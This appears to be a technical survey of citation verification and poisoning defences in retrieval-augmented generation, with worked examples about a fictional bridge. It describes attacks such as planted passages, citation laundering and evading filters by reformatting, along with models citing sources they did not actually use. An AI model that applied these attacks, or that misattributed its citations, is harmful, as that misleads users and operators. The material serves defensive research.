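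Most of the hard cases included a quotation attributed to the cited decision. Among those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time. A text search would have caught these without a model, so it makes sense to check quotations first and send only the remaining cases to a verifier.

A stricter prompt helped. It told the models to look for quoted words, not to count topical overlap alone as support, and not to claim that a page "expressly states" something unless it does. GPT-5 then caught 68.8% of the hard cases in opinions, but its false alarms rose from 11.6% to 16.9%. Verma concludes that the prompt made models flag more citations overall without making them better at telling supported claims from unsupported ones. That seems too pessimistic for Claude Opus 4.6, which caught 15 points more of the hard cases in opinions while its false alarms rose by one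 point.

Legal argument often works by analogy, so these rates may not carry over to simple facts such as the year a bridge opened. The same kind of mistake could still happen with such facts. For example, a page that mentions the Tarn Street Bridge, an opening ceremony and 1937 could describe the opening of the footpath rather than the bridge.

### When the verifier resembles the generator

Suppose a council notice from 1935 gives 1937 as the expected opening date, and the generator writes "opened in 1937". If the verifier is the same model, or a closely related one, it may well misread the notice in the same way. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) lists self-preference, a judge's bias towards its own output, among the known failures of model judges. Lu and colleagues found that models gain most from checking the work of a different model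 family, which also suggests using an unrelated verifier.

There is less direct evidence for citations. Qian and colleagues compared three verifiers on 200 ASQA questions, with Llama 3 8B as the generator. Citation F1 was 73.0 when Llama checked its own sentences, 79.2 with the much larger DeepSeek-R1 and 80.1 with TRUE. This is consistent with the generator and verifier sharing errors when they are the same model, but Llama 3 8B may be a weak verifier regardless of which model wrote the text.

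Agreement between verifiers from different companies can be quite informative. GauntletScore begins with two such models. When both confidently judged a claim supported, they were right 98.7% of the time, whereas 78% of all test claims were supported. But this happened for only a fifth of the claims, presumably the easier ones. The two models also tend to err in the same direction, since each accepted about a third of unsupported claims when used alone. Using different models reduces misreadings of a passage but can't correct errors in the passage itself.

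### Why a planted passage passes

The planted travel guide in the bridge example passes a support check as easily as a quotation check. It states that the bridge opened in 1937, so the verifier correctly finds support, and a better verifier would do so more reliably. The answer is wrong even though its citation recall and precision are both 100%.

A verifier that reads only the cited passage will miss contradicting evidence on other pages. Automated fact-checkers may find it because they retrieve several passages about a claim, then return a verdict of supported, refuted or not enough information, and a justification. *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether planted passages could mislead these fact-checkers. The attacker could add up to five passages per claim, but could not remove genuine evidence and had no access to the corpus, retriever or model. The test used 400 claims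 about general knowledge, science, climate and health, all of which GPT-4o had judged correctly from clean evidence.

With five planted passages per claim, the average attack success rate across eleven models was 86% when the system retrieved five passages and 75% when it retrieved ten, at least half of them genuine. With Llama 3.3 70B, one planted passage in a collection of 5.4 million produced the attacker's verdict on 58% of the general-knowledge claims. Attacks on a fact-checking agent that wrote its own search queries succeeded 88% to 94% of the time. The models, which included GPT-4o, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, are now old, and attacks may succeed less often on newer ones.

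Resistance depended heavily on what the verifier could already judge. Wu and colleagues sorted a separate sample of general-knowledge claims by GPT-4o's verdicts before the attack:

| GPT-4o's verdicts without and with clean retrieval | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Both correct | 52% |
| One "supported", the other "refuted" | 75% |
| Both "not enough information" | 98% |

The verifier accepted the planted account about half the time when its prior knowledge matched the genuine evidence, and almost always when it had no relevant prior knowledge.

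Some models also did better than others with the same passage. On the claim that sea level around Tuvalu isn't rising, the planted text cited a supposed leaked ministry report. Llama 3.3 70B relied on the report, while GPT-4o and o1-mini mentioned it but based their verdicts on the genuine evidence. In other cases, extra planted passages led the verifier to answer "not enough information", which Wu and colleagues count as a failed attack. The user still loses a correct verdict, but that is much better than getting a false one.

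The attack success rate rose by an average of 21 points when GPT-4o judged each passage separately and the system took the majority verdict. Wu and colleagues suggest that a genuine passage often covers only part of a claim and so is judged "not enough information", whereas planted passages get a definite verdict. This is a weakness of support as a signal, because it favors pages that address the exact claim, and a forger can write such a page.

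In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) surveyed 13 attacks that tamper with evidence and found defences against only two. Those two attacks add distracting neutral pages or omit details from genuine ones, so neither defence was designed for a fabricated page that argues for a false claim. They also reported that fact-checkers were especially vulnerable when no competing evidence was available. Much of the surveyed work used small models from before 2023, but the pattern matches Wu and colleagues' 98% figure and suggests that false claims are easiest to plant in data voids.

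### What support checking still removes

Support checking is meant to remove claims that no retrieved source makes, not to judge the sources, and generators still produce many such claims. Hobbs and Hinson cite a leaderboard from the company Vectara, on which the newest OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI models in October 2026 had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% when summarising a supplied text. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which about 30% of GPT-4o's statements lacked support even with web search. Long research tasks seem to make the problem worse. In earlier tests that Leung and colleagues describe, the accuracy of factual support fell by about 42% as agents went from 2 to 150 tool calls.

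Suppose a system writes 100 sentences, 10 of them unsupported, and the verifier performs at GauntletScore's average rates. It would catch about 8 of the 10 unsupported sentences but also reject about 16 of the 90 supported ones. Deleting every rejected sentence would lower the unsupported share of the text from 10% to about 3%, but it would remove twice as many supported sentences as unsupported ones. An operator would probably do better to send rejected sentences back for revision or mark them for the reader.

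Checking that the cited source supports the claim does little against a forger who can publish a page, beyond giving the operator a page to inspect when an answer turns out to be wrong. Removing that page fixes the answer only if the generator relied on it. The generator may not have, because a sentence it wrote from memory also passes the check if the software attaches a matching page afterwards.

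## Whether the cited source determined the answer

A citation is correct if the cited source supports the claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the source also had a causal effect on what the model wrote.

Wallat and colleagues give the example of someone asking a RAG system for the capital of Germany. The system retrieves one document stating that the capital is Berlin and another about Berlin's nightlife. The model writes "Berlin" based on its training, then looks for a document to cite. If it cites the first document, the citation is correct but unfaithful, because the model would have given the same answer without it. They call this post-rationalization. A model that had taken the answer from the document would produce the same text, so readers can't tell the difference.

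A reader who only wants to confirm that the capital is Berlin can do so from the cited document, even if it didn't determine the answer. Faithfulness matters more to an operator who has to find and remove the page that caused a wrong answer. A model that picks citations by matching words may also cite the nightlife document, which mentions Berlin but doesn't say that it is the capital.

### Planting a few words

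Adding irrelevant text to the context shouldn't change a faithful citation if the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. The model answered questions from Natural Questions using five documents. The researchers then took a short statement from each answer, added it to a different document, and asked the question again.

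The statement reappeared in 63% to 70% of the new answers. When it did, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was random, 57% if the model had earlier judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. The 57% is the share of these tests in which planting a few words in a document led the model to cite it, although the paper describes it as a share of citations. The share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful could be quite different.

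Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and added a control run without the planted words. In one version of the test, they altered passages that the answer already cited for another sentence and counted any citation of those passages. The model cited them 79% to 90% of the time with the planted words and 100% of the time without them, so the high rate only reflected how the researchers had chosen the passages.

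In their main test, the researchers added words to passages that the answer had not cited for the sentence in question, and counted only citations attached to that sentence. The control rate is zero because removing the added words restores the original input, and the model always gives the same output for the same input. The model cited the altered passage in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions, 9.1% and 14.8% on two other question sets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a set based on web pages. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary.

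The missing control doesn't explain why Command R+ did so much worse, because the control rate for uncited passages should be about zero for that model too. Counting every test, not only those in which the statement reappeared, would lower the 57% to between 36% and 40%, which is still more than double the Qwen model's rate. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the models, the prompts or the planted text.

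Both results can also be read more charitably, because a model told to answer only from the passages can reasonably cite the altered passage once it contains the words. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but haven't checked by hand how often this reading applies.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Two of the agents, Search-R1 and ReSearch, showed no significant difference from the original model on any question set. The third, R-Search, did slightly worse on all four sets, but the difference was significant on only one, where it was 3 percentage points. The experiment would probably have detected a change of 7 points or more. None of the rewards depended on whether the citations were right, so there was little reason for citations to improve. However, every model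 received the same five passages, and the agents might cite differently when they run their own searches.

### Changing a fact in the passages

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used a more direct test. They replaced a value in the retrieved passages, usually a year, with a false one and asked the question again. The model had relied on the passages if it gave the false value, and on memory if it repeated the original.

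The smallest model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, gave 1.2% of its answers from memory, compared with 13.3% for the 14-billion-parameter version and 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. The four largest models attached citations to 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about the same as for claims from the passages. A citation from one of these models is therefore almost no evidence of whether the model used the passages.

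These rates depend on how far the new value is from the original. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of answers from memory was 4.6% when the researchers changed a year by two to five years, and 16.3% when they changed it by more than a century. A model that ignores an absurd date is arguably behaving well, so the lower figure is probably the better estimate. The researchers' first attempt left the original value in some passage titles, and fixing this roughly halved the rates.

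Command R+ was the only model in these tests with more than 14 billion parameters, so the rates for current commercial systems are unknown. Within the Qwen family, larger models relied on memory more often. In about a quarter of cases, the largest gave the false value but warned that it looked wrong, which readers would find more useful than a choice made without warning.

Llama 3.1 8B seems to choose its citations partly separately from its answers. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) swapped the model's internal signals between a run with a relevant document and a run with an irrelevant one, to see which signals made it cite. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the question and the document. When they amplified the components involved by 20%, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had previously left out, and its answers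 barely changed.

### Measuring influence by deletion

To measure a source's influence, software can delete the source, run the generator again on the remaining ones, and compare the results. Comparing only the final answers would miss a source that made an answer much more likely without changing which answer came out on top. Guo (2026), in *CiteShade*, therefore compares the probabilities that the generator gives to possible answers. The influence of source $S_i$ is

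$$\Delta_i = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, S)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid Q, S \setminus \{S_i\})\big)$$

where $Q$ is the question, $S$ is the full set of sources and $p$ is the generator's probability distribution. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,r) = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{r(a)}$$

It is zero if the two distributions are identical. Guo's calculation ignores citation markers, so that the score reflects the content of the answer. If the answer cites source $b$, the causal citation gap is the largest influence of any source minus the influence of the cited one:

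$$\mathrm{CCG} = \max_i \Delta_i - \Delta_b$$

Suppose a system retrieves three sources about the Tarn Street Bridge: the planted travel guide, which gives 1937, and the council archive and the newspaper, which give 1931. With all three, the generator puts 90% on 1937 and 10% on 1931. These invented figures show what happens when the software deletes each source:

| Deleted source | New probability of 1937 | Influence |
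|---|---|---|
| Travel guide | 10% | 1.76 |
| Council archive | 95% | 0.02 |
| Newspaper | 93% | 0.01 |

For the travel guide, the calculation is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) = 1.76. If the generator answers 1937 and cites the council archive, the gap is 1.76 − 0.02 = 1.74, which shows that the cited source did not determine the answer. If it cites the travel guide instead, the gap is zero.

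KL divergence measures the size of a change but not its direction. The council archive has a small influence here because it contradicts the wrong answer, 1937, and deleting it makes that answer more likely. To find out what produced an answer, an operator should also check whether deleting the source makes that answer less likely.

Deletion scores only partly meet the definition of an external signal. Outside software chooses what to delete and compares the results, so the score doesn't rest on a generated statement that a source was used. But both of the probability distributions being compared still come from the generator. The operator also needs access to the generator's probabilities, which closed commercial models often don't provide.

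Training can also use deletion. *SelfCite* (2025) rewards a model when its statement stays likely with only the cited sentences in the context and becomes unlikely without them. This kind of reward addresses the problem Khan and Bhuyan found, because it depends on the citations as well as the answer.

### Citation laundering

Guo used these measures to study an attack called citation laundering. The attacker controls one retrieved source and wants the system to give a chosen wrong answer while citing a different, trusted source that contains no evidence for it. The attacker can't change the other sources, the generator or the prompt, and at least one source that supports the correct answer stays in the context.

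The experiments used six small open models, two question sets with 100 questions each, and three sources per question. On one set, MultiModalQA, the attack raised the share of answers containing the attacker's answer from 1% to 68% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Laundering was much less common, at 13%, because the model usually cited some other source or none. The results varied widely between models:

| Model | Cites the trusted source without an attack | Gives the attacker's answer | Gives it and cites the trusted source |
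|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 1% | 48% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25% | 68% | 13% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 36% | 85% | 64% |
| Phi-4-mini | 41% | 88% | 27% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60% | 80% | 9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% | 30% |

*Results on MultiModalQA for Guo's main attack, in which the planted source contains no instructions.*

When the planted source contained instructions, the laundering rate for Gemma-4-E4B reached 84%. Guo concludes that models that cite more readily are more vulnerable. A model that rarely cites can't launder much, but the pattern is weak among the other five models. Without an attack, Qwen3-8B cited the trusted source far more often than Gemma-4-E4B did, yet it laundered far less under attack.

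These tests placed the planted source directly in the context. In a separate test with a collection of about 500 documents, a standard retriever ranked the planted source in the top five results 97% of the time. A real corpus would have far more competing pages.

Guo then applied the deletion test to the 13 laundered answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The attacker's source was the most influential in only 5 of them. In 7, the cited source was the most influential, so the causal citation gap was zero and Guo counts the citation as honest. That seems too generous, because the cited source was chosen for containing no evidence for the wrong answer, and its influence may have come from contradicting that answer. Guo also reports that the attacker's source was the most influential in every case measured, but that result comes from a different measure on at most 20 answers per variant and leaves out the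 main attack.

A support check should catch laundering, because the cited source doesn't support the claim. Guo's checker rejected most laundered citations, but it also rejected 59% of the citations in answers with no attack.

### A defence based on the gap

Guo's defence calculates the causal citation gap for each answer that includes a citation. If the gap is above a threshold, the defence deletes the most influential source and generates a new answer. Guo set the threshold so that 95% of answers fell at or below it when there was no attack. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B on MultiModalQA, that threshold was zero.

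Against the main attack, the defence caught 46% of laundered answers and wrongly flagged 15% of the other answers with citations. Against the version with instructions, it caught 77% with 6% false alarms. Each detection rate comes from only 13 laundered answers, so the true rates could be quite different. Laundering fell from 13% to 7% for the main attack and to 3% for the version with instructions, and the model's accuracy without an attack stayed at 46%. In about 40% of flagged cases, the new answer was correct.

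In an adaptive test, the attacker knew about the defence and tried to make the cited source influential too. Laundering rose from 13% to 21% without the defence and from 7% to 12% with it. The detection rate hardly changed, at 43%, so the attacker gained mainly by producing more laundered answers rather than by making each one harder to detect.

The defence doesn't work well on Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, both of which laundered about twice as often as Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Even with no attack, these models often cite a source other than the most influential one, so their ordinary answers already have large gaps. A threshold high enough to allow for this catches no laundering, while a threshold of zero gives false alarm rates of 28% to 45%. An operator should therefore measure the gap on ordinary answers before relying on the defence.

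Testing by deletion takes one run of the generator with all the sources and another for each source deleted, so three sources take four runs and fifty take 51. *OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra runs by recording how much attention the model gives each source as it writes. On the model used to develop the method, the sources it picked had 77% to 96% of the effect of those picked by deletion, across video, audio and documents. However, the operator needs access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial services.

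The same researchers also compared deletion with the model's own citations. Hiding the passages that Qwen2.5-Omni-7B cited for a whole answer lowered the answer's probability about half as much as hiding the passages that deletion picked. For single sentences, hiding either set had a similar effect, so the model's citations were more informative when given sentence by sentence.

### When two sources say the same thing

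Suppose two retrieved pages contain the same false sentence, and either one alone would lead the generator to give the false answer. Deleting either page changes nothing because the other is still there. Both therefore get an influence of about zero, even though together they determined the answer.

In the five-passage version of the bridge example, three planted pages give 1937. Suppose that deleting the travel guide lowers the probability of 1937 only from 90% to 88%, an influence of 0.002, and that the other two planted pages score about the same. The council archive still scores 0.02 as evidence against 1937. If the newspaper scores no higher, an answer of 1937 that cites the archive has a gap of zero and passes. An answer that cites the travel guide has a small positive gap and fails when the threshold is zero, so the check gets both cases wrong. Planted pages that agree can therefore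 mask one another's influence, as can honest pages that repeat one another.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, handles duplicates better. The software adds the sources one at a time in many orders and averages how much each one changes the result. If two pages are identical, whichever comes first gets all the credit, so on average each gets half.

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, compared these methods on answers that PoisonedRAG had corrupted. Llama 3.1 8B read 50 retrieved passages per question. The attacker had planted five, and each method had to name the five passages most responsible for the answer:

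| Method | Planted passages found | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Delete each passage in turn | 24–34% | 19–33 |
| Ask the model which passages it used | 62–74% | about 1 |
| Shapley value | 72–82% | 108–152 |
| Give the model each passage alone | 76–87% | about 2 |
| TracLLM | 79–89% | 96–144 |

*Ranges across Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO.*

TracLLM combines several of these scores and searches groups of passages before single ones. Deletion did worst by far, even though it took much longer than asking the model. However, planted text can easily manipulate the model's response. GPT-4o found 78% to 88% of the planted passages when asked, but only 37% to 55% when they were written to discourage it from citing them.

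Giving the model each passage alone was fast and accurate, since each planted passage could produce the wrong answer by itself. This method works badly when passages have an effect only in combination. In a test with GPT-4o-mini where two planted passages worked together, it found 36% of them, while TracLLM found 91%.

A model's memory can hide a source's influence, as a duplicate can. If the model already knows a fact, deleting the passage that states it may change little, even if the model used that passage. Abbas and colleagues tested whether deletion scores could separate answers based on memory from answers based on passages. They used AUROC, the chance that a score correctly ranks a random pair of answers, one of each kind, where guessing gives 0.5. Deletion scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models. *ContextCite* (2024), an earlier method that removes many random combinations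 of sources and fits a simple model to the results, scored 0.51 on the one model they tried.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

Finding the responsible pages is easier once someone knows that an answer is wrong. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGOrigin, a system that starts from a user's complaint. It scores each candidate text on how closely the text matches the question and how likely a model is to give the wrong answer after reading only that text. It then splits the texts into two groups by score and identifies the higher-scoring group as responsible. Because RAGOrigin doesn't rely on deleting one text at a time, duplicates don't hide each other's influence on the answer.

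In tests with GPT-4o-mini as the generator, covering nine attacks and five question sets, RAGOrigin missed almost none of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 3% of the other texts it examined. It took about two seconds per complaint. Removing the flagged texts cut the attack success rate to 1% or less. An earlier system, from *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), worked about as well on attacks aimed at a specific wrong answer, but missed more than half of the planted texts in attacks designed to make the generator refuse to answer.

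These results depend on the complaint being honest and the error coming from a planted text. RAGOrigin's sorting step always produces a higher group, so if a user falsely reports a correct answer, the method could well flag the pages that support that answer. Deleting those pages automatically would give attackers another way to damage the corpus. A person should confirm that the answer is wrong before the operator removes anything.

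Newer tools need less information or give more precise results. The method in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) looks for the attacker's answer without needing it as input, so it could run before anyone complains. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) traces an error to particular words within a passage, so an operator could correct one sentence in a long page and keep the rest.

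### Influential sources can be false

When Abbas and colleagues changed the first iPhone's release date to 1967 in the retrieved passages, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model said Apple had released it on June 29, 1967, and cited two of the altered passages. The citations were faithful because the model took the year from the passages, but the answer was off by forty years.

When poisoning succeeds, the cited source often did determine the answer. In the three-source bridge example, the travel guide is by far the most influential source, so a generator that answers 1937 and cites the guide has a causal citation gap of zero. Training a model to cite more faithfully would make it more reliable at citing the guide but no less likely to repeat the guide's error. To find out that the year is wrong, the operator would have to compare the guide with other evidence, such as the remaining passages.

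## Agreement among retrieved passages

The simplest way to compare the travel guide with the other passages is to count how many passages give each year. Passages written in good faith about a settled fact tend to agree, but the count is only useful if no passage can influence how the system reads the others.

### Why each passage needs its own reading

If an operator gives the generator all the passages and asks which answer most of them support, a single planted passage can change how the generator interprets the rest. Asking several models doesn't solve this. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that filters documents, ranks the remaining ones by a trust score, and then puts the question, with the same passages, to three models from different companies (Claude, Mistral Small and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2).

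In one experiment, the researchers used 100 questions from Natural Questions and chose how many of the five passages in the context were planted:

| Planted passages among the five | Attack success rate | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

*Agreement is the share of the panel that gave the most common answer.*

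The three-model panel agreed most when every passage was planted and nearly every answer was wrong. Agreement was almost as high when no passages were planted, so an operator could not use it to tell a clean context from a fully poisoned one. The models came from separate companies but made the same mistakes because they read the same text. On several questions, Claude answered correctly but the other two outvoted it.

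The trust score has a similar problem. Part of it is a consistency score, which measures how much of a passage's wording also occurs in the other retrieved passages. Planted passages overtook honest ones once they made up 21% of the context on Natural Questions, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS MARCO. The results on Natural Questions and HotpotQA contradict Mohanty and colleagues' assumption that honest passages would score higher as long as they outnumbered the planted ones.

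Planted passages about one question all support the same answer, so they share a lot of vocabulary. Honest passages by different writers usually share less, though MS MARCO's web snippets contain a lot of common boilerplate. The researchers wrongly predicted that MS MARCO would cross over below 21%, so even people who know the method well can misjudge the crossover. An operator would have to measure it on their own documents.

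The full defence cut the attack success rate of the original PoisonedRAG texts on Natural Questions from 79% to 1%, almost entirely because of its first filter. An attacker who knew how that filter worked got past it by changing only the formatting of the texts. With this change, the attack success rate on Natural Questions was 62% with the defence and 56% without it. On HotpotQA, it was 85% with the defence and 86% without.

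### How RobustRAG combines separate answers

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, which uses a strategy called isolate-then-aggregate. In a separate run for each passage, the model answers the question from that passage alone, or replies "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help. A planted passage can therefore corrupt only the answer drawn from it. Software then combines the answers.

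The separate answers are still generated text, but ordinary software counts them, so the result is at least partly an external signal.

For multiple-choice questions, the software can take the most common answer. Free text is harder because "1931" and "It opened to traffic in 1931" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG has two ways to handle this.

The secure keyword method works as follows:

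1. The software drops every "I don't know" and extracts the keywords from each remaining answer. It counts a keyword only once per answer, so a planted passage gains nothing by repeating itself.
2. It keeps the keywords that occur in enough answers. For short answers, the threshold is a fifth of the remaining answers or three answers, whichever is lower.
3. The model answers the question again from the surviving keywords, in alphabetical order and without any passages.

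The secure decoding method combines the readings as the model writes. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. RobustRAG gets these probabilities separately for each passage and adds them up. Since no probability can exceed 1, one planted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. If the token with the highest total leads the second by more than a set margin, RobustRAG uses it. Otherwise, it uses the token the model would have chosen without any passages.

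The decoding method keeps more detail in long answers, but it needs access to the model's probabilities. The keyword method works with any model.

### What the certificate guarantees

Testing a defence against known attacks can make it look safer than it is, because someone may later find a better attack. Xiang and colleagues therefore calculate a certificate for each question, which is the lowest quality the answer could have if an attacker added up to $k'$ passages. The attacker can know everything about the defence, write anything in the planted passages, and place them at any rank.

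$$\tau = \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} M(r, a)$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of all answers RobustRAG could give under such an attack, $a$ is the correct answer, and $M$ scores an answer against $a$. For short questions, $M$ is 1 if the answer contains $a$ and 0 otherwise.

An attacker could write any of infinitely many passages, but their effect on the keyword counts is limited. Suppose the threshold is two answers and the attacker adds one passage. A keyword in two or more honest answers always survives. A keyword in one honest answer survives only if the answer from the planted passage also contains it. A keyword in no honest answer, such as a false year, can reach a count of only one, so it never survives. The software can therefore try every possible set of surviving keywords and check the answer each one produces. If there are too many sets to try, it records a certificate of zero.

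The researchers tested 100 questions from each of two sets, with ten passages per question from Google Search and one planted passage. These results are for Llama 2 7B:

| Question set and method | Correct, no attack | Correct, PoisonedRAG attack | Certified minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, ordinary RAG | 61% | 9% | None |
| RealtimeQA, keywords | 64% | 64% | 34% |
| RealtimeQA, decoding | 61% | 60% | 31% |
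| Natural Questions, ordinary RAG | 57% | 33% | None |
| Natural Questions, keywords | 56% | 55% | 31% |
| Natural Questions, decoding | 53% | 51% | 36% |

RobustRAG lost almost no accuracy under the actual attack, but its certified minimum accuracy is only about half to two thirds as high as its accuracy under that attack. The gap exists partly because the minimum also covers attacks nobody has tried, and partly because it is calculated conservatively. On multiple-choice questions, where the software only counts votes, the certified minimum was 69%, but it fell to zero when five of the ten passages could be planted.

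The calculation starts from clean passages and a known correct answer. A developer can use it to compare defences on a test set, but an operator can't use it to certify an answer to a new question, because the retrieved passages may already include planted ones.

### How large a lead is safe

For a plain majority vote, it is easy to work out how many planted passages the result can withstand. Suppose $n_1$ passages give the correct answer and $n_2$ give the most popular wrong one, and an attacker replaces $k'$ passages. In the worst case, every replaced passage had given the correct answer and every replacement gives the runner-up. The correct answer still wins if

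$$n_1 - k' > n_2 + k'$$

which is the same as

$$n_1 - n_2 > 2k'$$

Each replacement reduces the lead by two votes, because the correct answer loses one vote and the runner-up gains one. No other wrong answer can catch up in fewer replacements, since it starts with no more votes than the runner-up and gains at most one per replacement.

Suppose ten passages about the Tarn Street Bridge produce seven votes for 1931, one for 1937 and two abstentions, so the lead is six:

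| Passages replaced | Votes for 1931 | Votes for 1937 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 | 1931 wins |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 1931 wins |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 1931 wins |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | Tie |

The vote tolerates two replacements, because 6 is greater than 4. It doesn't tolerate three, because 6 is not greater than 6.

Xiang and colleagues mainly study a weaker attacker who can add passages but not choose which ones to remove. If the system always reads ten passages, the added ones push out those ranked lowest. The correct answer is safe if it leads by more than $k'$ votes among the passages that remain. Suppose the three lowest-ranked passages in the example are the two abstentions and one vote for 1931. After the attacker adds three passages, 1931 still wins by six votes to four. If the three lowest-ranked passages had all been votes for 1931, the result would be a tie. The decoding method applies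 a similar rule to each token, using probability totals instead of votes.

Unlike the certificate, the $2k'$ rule also works on a live question. If the winning answer leads by more than $2k'$ votes, restoring up to $k'$ replaced passages cannot change the winner, because each restoration shifts the lead by at most two votes. The operator still has to guess how many passages an attacker could have replaced, and the original passages may have been wrong.

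In the five-passage bridge example, 1937 wins by three votes to two. Replacing one passage could reverse that result, so an operator who follows the rule would mark the answer as uncertain. But if the attacker plants three more passages and the system retrieves all eight, 1937 wins by six votes to two. That lead would survive any one replacement, so a larger attack can make the false answer look more secure.

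### Contradiction graphs and search rank

The keyword method discards most of the text before the model writes its final answer. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate answers only to decide which passages to keep, and the generator then reads those passages in full.

Their software first gets one answer per passage, as RobustRAG does. An entailment model then compares every pair of answers, and the software marks a pair as contradictory if the model gives contradiction a probability above 0.5. Next, the software looks for the largest group of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, which is the maximum independent set of a graph that links contradictory passages. For up to about 20 passages, it can check every group in milliseconds. For longer lists, it repeatedly samples smaller sets of passages, favouring those with higher reliability weights,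 and combines the results.

If two groups are the same size, the software keeps the one with higher-ranked passages. Suppose a search returns four passages about the bridge. The first and third give 1931, and the second and fourth give 1937, so the software keeps the first and third. If a fifth passage also gives 1937, the software keeps the three that give 1937, regardless of rank.

Whether rank can be trusted depends on the retriever. Shen and colleagues argue that an attacker will find it harder to take the top places than the lower ones, because search engines have fought manipulation for more than two decades. Xiang and colleagues assume an attacker can manipulate rank. Shen and colleagues' argument is reasonable for a major web search engine but much weaker for a private corpus whose retriever measures only similarity to the question, since an attacker writes planted passages to be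 similar. In that case, the tie-break could favour the attacker.

If the contradiction test were perfect and fewer than half of the passages were planted, ReliabilityRAG would discard exactly the planted ones. For an imperfect test, Shen and colleagues prove only that the chance of keeping a planted passage shrinks exponentially as the number of passages grows, provided that at most a fifth of the passages are planted and the test's error rates are low enough.

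The proof requires fairly low error rates. With ten passages, two of them planted, the test must report false contradictions in fewer than about 6% of pairs of honest passages, and this limit falls as the number of passages grows. The system's entailment model gets about 9% of a standard test wrong and 30% of a deliberately difficult one. Those figures include other kinds of error, so the relevant rates may be lower, but it isn't clear that the proof covers the system as built.

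Shen and colleagues report better resistance to attacks than earlier methods, including on long answers, and high accuracy when there is no attack. Their stated limitations include ambiguous questions and questions for which the passages have no consistent majority.

### Comparing passages by their vectors

Running the generator on every passage is slow. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing vectors instead of answers. It forms all 56 possible groups of three from eight retrieved passages and represents each group as a vector. For each group, it finds the smallest distance within which more than half of all the groups lie, then picks the group with the shortest such distance. It combines the three passages in that group into a weighted average vector for the generator.

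The method relies on groups without planted passages being in the majority. For $k$ passages in groups of $n$, with $k'$ planted, this means

$$\binom{k-k'}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{k}{n}$$

With one planted passage among eight, 35 of the 56 groups are clean. With two, only 20 are clean, so the condition fails. A unanimous vote of eight separate answers would tolerate three replacements. PRA-RAG tolerates fewer because each planted passage appears in 21 of the groups.

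Tan and colleagues compared PRA-RAG with RobustRAG's keyword method on Natural Questions, using PoisonedRAG texts for about a fifth of the eight passages:

| Model and defence | Correct, no attack | Correct, attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, none | 61% | 26% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B, RobustRAG | 67% | 66% | 9% |
| Mistral-7B, PRA-RAG | 60% | 62% | 1% |
| Vicuna-7B, none | 67% | 31% | 45% |
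| Vicuna-7B, RobustRAG | 48% | 40% | 8% |
| Vicuna-7B, PRA-RAG | 53% | 49% | 1% |

PRA-RAG had a lower attack success rate than RobustRAG with both models, but RobustRAG gave more correct answers with Mistral-7B. With GPT-5-mini, the newest model tested, PRA-RAG kept the attack success rate between 0% and 9% across four attacks and three question sets, and its accuracy under attack was 41% to 59%.

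PRA-RAG's guarantee limits how far planted passages can move the final vector, but it doesn't directly guarantee a correct answer. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the average limit under the PoisonedRAG attack was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees, which leaves room for a substantial change in meaning.

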